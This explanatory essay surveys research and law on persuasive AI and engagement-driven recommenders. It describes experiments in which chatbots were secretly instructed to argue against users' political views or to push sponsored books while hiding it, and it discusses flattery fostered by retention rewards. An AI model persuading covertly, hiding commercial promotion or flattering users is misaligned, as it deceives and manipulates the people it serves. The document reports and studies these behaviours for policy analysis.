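The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. In the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made about 50% more checkable claims, but their improvement could be due to chance. None of the 275 people the researchers assessed individually had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

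Speed explains much of this advantage. A typical AI reply had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. People had to type every word, with no prepared text to paste in, so experts might do better in speech or with notes.

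The AI could also persuade people to give more money to charity. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

These effects fade. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the effect kept fading at that rate, almost nothing would be left after ten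 months, so the 14% of the AI's effect that remained in the political study suggests that a small part of the change fades much more slowly. The comparison is rough because the models and issues differed.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In these experiments, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. Velez and colleagues instead tested a chatbot that had to wait for a political subject to come up. They built an assistant with features such as web search and voice, and 3,160 registered voters in three American states used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some people's assistants had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally, while the others had an ordinary assistant. At the end, some of those with the ordinary assistant had one openly persuasive conversation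 on the same subject.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to the covert argument had encountered a mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but by the end 40% had still seen no mention. The researchers had chosen basic income because it relates to work, money and AI, but the assistant raised it in about 3.4% of conversations.

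Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that the hidden instruction had an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who received at least one argument because of it, about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The assistant typically spent only 54 words on basic income in these conversations, compared with 212 in open ones. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received over twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

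Participants also gave their opinions immediately after the open conversation, which favoured it in the comparison. If 40% of its effect remained after a month, as in the 2025 study, the shift would be about 8 percentage points, still much larger than the covert effect.

The experiment tested a model instructed, not trained, to persuade covertly. Training might teach a model to choose better moments to persuade or better arguments. A company could also slant answers on many topics or rely on biased sources, and either might have a larger effect. By comparison, seven weeks of X's algorithmic feed moved the views of people new to it by 0.12 standard deviations, although on a different set of questions.

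### Exposure and measurement

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. The average effect on a population is roughly

$$\text{share who receive the message} \times \text{average effect on those who receive it}$$

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion measures only what happens when people have no choice about exposure. The overall effect also depends on how many people are reached. An open conversation that moves people by 21 points but reaches 1% of users changes overall support by 0.2 points, while a passing mention that moves people by 2 points and reaches 60% changes it by 1.2 points.

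Few people seem to seek political conversations with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and requests for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The low rate of political conversations makes such comparisons hard to interpret, because an advertisement can reach people who never asked about politics.

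Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI's advantage carried over to ordinary life, its effects should already be visible, and that they aren't. The covert experiment supports his scepticism about large effects. But small effects would be hard to detect without an experiment, because nobody can observe how an election would have gone without chatbots.

Training is also difficult because changes in opinion are hard to measure. The reward model in the 2025 study relied on people rating their opinions before and after each conversation, which users of an ordinary chatbot don't do. A company could infer opinions from later messages, but most people would never mention the subject again. Even with about 2,500 people answering a weekly survey, Velez and colleagues could not detect the covert effect in any single week. They detected it only in the final survey, which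 had three questions instead of one. By the usual statistical standards, a survey of that kind would need about 65,000 respondents to detect a difference of 0.01 standard deviations between two covert styles. A large platform could run a few such tests to choose between versions of a chatbot, but it could not learn from them which individual replies had persuaded people.

Persuasion that users notice can also put them off. People with the covert assistant were slightly more likely to say it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They used it as much as other participants used theirs during the experiment, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week. A company that rewarded retention as well as persuasion would therefore have some reason to reduce persuasion that users notice.

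### Clicks and sales as a reward

Companies can observe clicks and purchases without a survey, and Meta has trained a language model on this kind of signal. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, which suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text. Its reward comes from the click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click.

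Advertisers on Facebook had often tested several texts with the same image and target audience. The engineers turned these tests into pairs, labelled the text with more clicks as the better one, and trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on them. Training on pairs made the reward model better at ranking similar texts than training on the click rates themselves. The engineers then trained the language model using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They also subtracted a penalty for each token, because the language model tended to write advertisements that were too long.

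Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers. Advertisers given AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher, in relative terms, than those given a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. They also created 18.5% more variations of their text. The test's main measures were clicks, views and the number of advertisements, which do not show whether the new wording was more misleading.

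The engineers would have preferred to reward purchases, but they were too rare. The number of views needed to detect a given percentage improvement is inversely proportional to how often the event happens. If one click in 50 leads to a purchase, learning from purchases takes about 50 times as many views. Clicks are easier to learn from, but rewarding them also favours text that attracts people who then decide not to buy.

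A shopping chatbot can affect a purchase more directly. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent readers of e-books chose a book from a real catalogue using either a search page or one of five models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no promotion. The score reported below is the average across people.

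| How the service promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, near the top of the results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The conversation had little effect until the model began to promote particular books. Everyone had come to choose a book and wanted recommendations, so exposing them to persuasion was not an obstacle. Most people probably also cared less about which novel they got than about their political opinions. The warning and labels reduced the effect only slightly, and the reduction could be due to chance.

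Salvi and colleagues also let each person swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups, so people seemed to value the promoted choices about as much as the others. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, but most of those who had kept their book still did.

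These chatbots followed instructions and were not trained on sales. A seller could easily add this training, because every conversation ends with a recorded choice. Training that rewarded sales of sponsored books would favour whatever wording sold them, and it might find more effective methods than a prompt does. The loss of customers would limit this only if many left. If a service's only income were a fixed commission on each sponsored book, then at the rates in the table it would earn more by persuading people than by only showing sponsored books first, unless persuasion cut the number of future visits by more than 56%. People in the experiment were more satisfied with the chatbots than with the search page, so the company might not notice a problem from satisfaction ratings either.

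Returns and complaints could correct some of this, such as when a phone case is made of the wrong material. They would not show that a reader enjoyed the sponsored book but would have preferred another. Advertisers can also edit or reject AdLlama's suggestions before the public sees them, whereas a sales chatbot writes directly to the customer, who may be the only person to read its messages.

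## Changing what is rewarded: product choices, company rules and law

A company can stop rewarding compulsive or misleading material, but it sets objectives in more places than the formula that scores posts or replies. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, distinguish four levels of objective, based on a workshop with people from seven platforms. The ranking formula contains predictions, such as the chance of a click. Tests lasting a week or two determine which changes the company releases. Teams have goals for the next six to twelve months, and the company has targets such as daily users or revenue. A firm could remove viewing time from its formula and still release only the changes that increase viewing time in tests.

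### Asking whether a post was worth the time

Some platforms ask a small random sample of users about a single post, for example whether it was worth their time. As YouTube does with its star ratings, they predict everyone else's answers, and they add the prediction to the ranking score with its own weight:

$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a\,P(a) + w_s\,P(\text{worth my time})$$

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. One reported a weak correlation, around 0.2, between predicted and actual answers. Such predictions can still help, because a feed chooses from many posts. If answers follow a bell curve, the post with the highest predicted score out of 100 will on average score half a standard deviation above the mean, compared with 2.5 standard deviations if the predictions were perfect.

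In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by its predictions of whether users would say they were "worth your time", which cut views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term user retention, but the researchers knew of no clear public evidence for this.

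Survey answers depend heavily on wording. For example, people often give different answers when asked whether a post angers them and whether it would anger others. They also rarely choose below four on five-point scales, so YouTube once offered options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Random surveys are hard for outsiders to manipulate because the company decides whom to ask. The company itself can manipulate them more easily, by trying out questions until one produces the ranking it already wanted. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

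Ranking posts by survey answers can also favour views the reader already holds. Milli and colleagues built their alternative Twitter feed by taking about 20 tweets per person and keeping the ten they most wanted to see. Hostility fell almost entirely because tweets from the other political side disappeared, along with their attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not rise. With only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, the researchers couldn't tell whether people would welcome civil posts from opponents if more were available.

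### Quality scores and delayed effects

A quality score rates the post itself, regardless of who sees it. Paid raters or classifiers might mark the post as clickbait, copied material or useful advice. Giving weight to quality usually reduces engagement somewhat at first, but in several published tests the loss later reversed. In two tests in the table that made the product worse, engagement rose at first, but the gain later reversed.

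| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Above the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Above the comparison group after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality terms for a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |
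| Bing deliberately showed less relevant search results | People searched more to finish the same task | They came back less often |

These examples come from Cunningham and colleagues and from *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports a second workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants thought such reversals were rare, and that the literature exaggerates them because they make good stories. In 95% of 200 Netflix tests, the decision on whether to release a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. Exceptions mostly involved quality signals, pricing and games that pushed too hard for revenue. Most changes that raise engagement now will therefore probably raise it later too, and a company can't assume that it will recover a short-term loss.

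Companies look for the exceptions with a *holdout group*, a random set of users who keep the old version for months or years. Workshop participants said that on social media a ranking change often takes about a month to produce half its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect builds up smoothly, a two-week test would measure only a little over a quarter of it, and would need about 13 times as many users to detect it as a test that measured the full effect.

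Holdouts require engineers to maintain two versions and the company to withhold what it believes is a better product from some of its users. Teams also tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large, so the tests that run long give a biased picture. Most companies instead predict the long-term result from short-term measures, which teams can game. One participant described a team that finds a link between activity at seven days and at 60 days, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. This raises the short-term number, but that number no longer predicts the long-term one.

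Instagram changed its notification model to predict how much a notification raises the chance that someone opens the app. Suppose one person has an 80% chance of opening the app with a notification and a 79% chance without it, while another has a 30% chance with it and a 20% chance without it. A model that predicts clicks may rank the first person higher, although notifying the second adds ten times as many visits. Meta (2022) reported that targeting this difference let Instagram send far fewer notifications without any fall in engagement.

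None of these results shows that users became better off. In a 2018 study of 100,000 people, Facebook compared users who had its "meaningful social interaction" ranking with users who went without it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. Hiding like counts on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on well-being. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

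### Approval across divided groups

*Bridging-based ranking* favours material that appeals to people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, originally called Birdwatch, where volunteers write corrections to posts and rate each other's notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe a program that predicts how rater u will rate note n, with 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful:

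$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is the rater's leniency. The program infers positions for the rater and the note, f_u and f_n, on a scale of viewpoints. The predicted rating is higher if both have the same sign. i_n is the note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint, and the original version of the program published a note if i_n was at least 0.40. When fitting the formula, it penalised large values of μ and i five times as heavily as large values of f, so it attributed approval to a shared viewpoint where possible.

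In a simplified example without μ or leniency, each rater is at −1 or +1 on the scale. Note A gets 18 helpful ratings from one side and two unhelpful ratings from the other. Note B gets ten ratings from each side, and eight of each ten are helpful.

| | Helpful ratings | i_n without penalties | i_n with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Note B | 80% | 0.80 | 0.70 |

A simple vote would prefer A, but only B passes the threshold.

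In an A/B test, people who saw notes under tweets were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet those tweets. In a survey, notes chosen by the formula made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by a supermajority vote. Twitter had used the same survey to select the formula, which may have inflated that result. In the next survey, the reduction was about 26%.

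When notes need agreement across groups, a correct note that one side refuses to accept may never appear. The method also rewards anyone who can fake agreement. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) used X's historical data to show that accounts placed at different points on the viewpoint scale could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold, with fewer than ten ratings each. X has since added a filter based on a sample of the wider population of raters. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulates the opposite attack, in which a minority votes down helpful notes. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes giving more influence to raters whose judgements track quality. On popular notes, this reached the original method's accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings, and coordinated attacks moved the scores much less.

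In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues gave 9,386 Americans a browser extension that changed their desktop feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some people kept the normal ranking, and the rest received one of five alternatives. Averaged over the five, hostility between parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. One part of that measure, the gap between how warmly people felt towards each party, narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X. The researchers conclude that X's ranking could have served both business and society better.

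The evidence for bridging itself is weaker than this average suggests. Two of the five alternatives had a statistically significant effect on hostility, one that added credible news and one that promoted constructive posts while demoting toxic ones. Promoting constructive posts alone had no significant effect, and neither did replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value. That replacement also reduced time on X. Three of the ten planned main outcomes changed significantly, so chance could explain some of the results. However, all five alternatives moved hostility in the same direction, and the change was similar in size to that in Piccardi's earlier experiment on X.

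People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the added news and with posts that challenged political stereotypes. A platform that judged these rankings by user satisfaction would have had reason to reject them. Bridging has no direct equivalent for a private chatbot, because only one person reads and rates each reply.

### Controls and defaults

Users can correct a ranking themselves if the product lets them block topics, ask for less of something or choose a chronological feed, but few do. Most platforms at the 2023 workshop said that only a few per cent of users changed such settings, not counting following accounts, although one had raised participation tenfold with prompts. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid like counts when the option was off by default, while 35% kept them hidden when it was on by default.

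Even rare negative feedback can be a useful training signal. In 2022 Facebook added predictions of negative feedback to its ranking. People became 3.3% more likely to call posts worth their time, and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. To limit abuse of this feedback by organised groups, some platforms cap each person's influence or give more weight to users with a record of reliable reports.

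A chronological feed removes the engagement objective, but also the quality terms platforms have added to their rankings. In the 2020 election experiments, it cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. It also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

### What companies say they optimise for

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it did not judge ChatGPT by time spent or clicks, but did pay attention to whether people came back each day, week or month. In January 2026, when it announced advertising in ChatGPT, it said again that it did not optimise for time spent. Return visits are a better sign of usefulness than long sessions, but they can still favour flattery, as the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest.

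OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) announced a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot that prolonged conversations for their own sake would be hard to reconcile with this value.

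The new version also drops much of the detailed style guidance, which gives models more room for judgement but may leave outsiders with fewer specific rules to test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

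A document like OpenAI's Model Spec describes the behaviour a company wants, but models learn from the rewards used in training. The Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully meet the new version of the spec and says it is exploring new training methods.

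Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* describes how OpenAI changed the default GPT-5 model in October 2025, training it to notice when someone was treating ChatGPT as a main source of emotional support and to encourage contact with other people and professional help. OpenAI reported 65–80% fewer failing replies across its tests of sensitive conversations. The company wrote the standards for those tests, which measure the model's replies, not whether people become less dependent on it. OpenAI has also added reminders to take a break during long sessions, which change the interface but not the reward.

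Other companies make similar statements. Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that people should return to the chatbot because it adds value to their lives, not out of compulsion. Mark Zuckerberg told a Los Angeles jury in February 2026 that Meta had moved away from its earlier goals for time spent. Elon Musk has said X aims to maximise "unregretted" user time. X's published weights allow a partial check on this. Their closest equivalent to a measure of regret is a penalty applied when a user is predicted to press "not interested".

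Meta's report on training with hearts gives the weight on hearts in each experimental version and the effects of each weight, which shows how much more a company could disclose. To check that training follows a rule against optimising for engagement, an outsider would need similar details for the released model, along with the measures used to decide on its release.

### European law

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only when the distortion seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances.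 Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Regulators do not have to prove that a company wanted to distort behaviour, because the ban applies to a system with either that objective or that effect. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission added that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or by gaming human feedback, without anyone intending it to. That would cover a system like the therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues simulated. The ban applies to the resulting behaviour and not to the reward itself, so a company may reward thumbs-ups or viewing time as long as the system's behaviour stays below the ban's threshold. Ordinary flattery would seldom cause harm serious enough to count.

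The Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer to regulating what recommender systems optimise for. Every online platform with a recommender, apart from small firms, must explain the main criteria behind its recommendations, but not the exact weights. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of the recommender that does not rely on profiling. Articles 34 and 35 require these large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design creates, including risks to mental health. The DSA lists changes to recommender systems as one way to reduce those risks.

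The European Commission's first completed case in this area concerned rewards given to users. TikTok Lite, a version of the app launched in France and Spain in 2024, gave people points for watching and liking videos, and they could exchange the points for vouchers. TikTok withdrew the scheme after the Commission opened proceedings, and in August 2024 it made a binding commitment not to bring the scheme back in the EU. The case did not address the reward used to train TikTok's recommender.

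In February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok's design. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that infinite scrolling can put people into "autopilot mode", and TikTok's reply that the findings were "categorically false". The fine could be up to 6% of the parent company's worldwide turnover. In July the Commission made similar findings against Facebook and Instagram. *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scrolling, and *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (MediaPost, 2026) lists personalised recommendations among the features at issue.

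Scrolling and autoplay are parts of the interface, so a company could remove them and keep training on viewing time. The finding that the Commission issued against TikTok on 6 November 2026 is harder to satisfy with interface changes. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the finding concerns the repeated recommendation of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image, based on what a person watched before. The Commission concluded that TikTok had not properly assessed how its recommender creates this risk or done enough to reduce it. Isola notes that the same reasoning could apply to other large platforms with similar feeds.

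TikTok might comply by limiting how often such videos appear in a row, without changing the main objective. Such a limit would resemble the rules X applies after computing its score. Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that binding design rules are needed instead of quick fixes. The Commission's findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them or offer commitments before it decides.

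### American laws and the Los Angeles verdict

California and New York both passed laws on "addictive feeds" in 2024. Platforms need a parent's consent to give a minor a feed that selects posts using information about that user, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the user follows. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules.

These laws define an "addictive feed" by the data it uses, not by what it maximises. A feed would need parental consent if it used teenagers' past behaviour to predict which posts each of them would say were worth their time, and ranked posts accordingly, but not if it showed every teenager the posts with the most clicks nationally. The restriction may still weaken the engagement objective, because a recommender predicts much less accurately without a user's personal history.

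Laws on companion chatbots mostly deal with disclosure and emergencies. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements. Under it, operators must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, and people harmed by a violation can sue.

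Two proposals in California would have affected training more directly. An earlier draft of SB 243 required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging greater use, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the law. Another bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably prioritise validating their beliefs over factual accuracy or safety, or optimise engagement at the expense of its safeguards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, arguing that it could amount to a total ban on such chatbots for minors.

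Courts have so far concentrated on design and harm. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The case was a test for thousands of similar claims. Her lawyers focused on product design because a federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. The jury decided that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to the Associated Press article *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

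Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube. Both companies have appealed, YouTube in July according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Damages do not specify what a recommender may maximise, and $6 million is a trivial sum for either company. Thousands of successful claims, however, would give them a financial reason to count harm in their company targets, and they could then count it in release decisions and ranking formulas too.

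### Objections and replies

Technology companies argue that choosing which posts to show is a form of expression, like editing a newspaper, and that the First Amendment to the US Constitution therefore limits what a state can require. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court largely accepted this argument for feeds that apply a platform's own standards, but the majority left open whether it also holds for an algorithm that responds only to how users behave. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block California's feed restriction as a whole, but blocked a rule requiring platforms to hide like counts from minors by default.

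A feed that purely maximises engagement is harder to defend as expression than one that also promotes what the company considers good information. A state might therefore find it easier to restrict a pure engagement objective than to tell a platform which qualities to reward. A requirement to promote bridging posts would be especially open to legal challenge, because officials would be favouring some political speech over other speech.

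Another objection is that regulation is paternalistic, because adults may reasonably enjoy things that a regulator considers a waste of time. Part of the reply is that whoever sets the default already influences what people see, and at present that is the company. In the Meta figures, far more people ended up with hidden like counts when hiding them was the default. This is a better argument for giving people real choices than for choosing for them, and it doesn't show which default people would prefer after careful thought. The case for stricter rules is stronger for children, whom most of the American laws cover, although age checks can require adults to prove their age too.

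Proving what a system was optimised for may be the hardest problem in practice. A company can train a system on a harmless reward and still use release tests that favour addictive versions, and a model trained on many signals has no single purpose that an investigator can read from its parameters. Internal records help. Under the DSA, the Commission can demand explanations of a platform's algorithms, and in September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain, among other things, how their companion chatbots make money from engagement. A law can avoid the question by regulating effects, as the AI Act does in part, but then somebody has to show that the system caused the harm.

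In 2025 the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, proposed that platforms disclose what their recommenders optimise for, run long-term holdout experiments, which companies already use, and publish audited results. The experiments would capture effects from every level of objective, including the selection of versions that happens outside the ranking formula. They would also expose some users to a version that the company suspects is worse. Unless the rules specified which outcomes to measure, a company could choose only those on which its product did well. Even a properly run holdout would miss changes in what authors publish.
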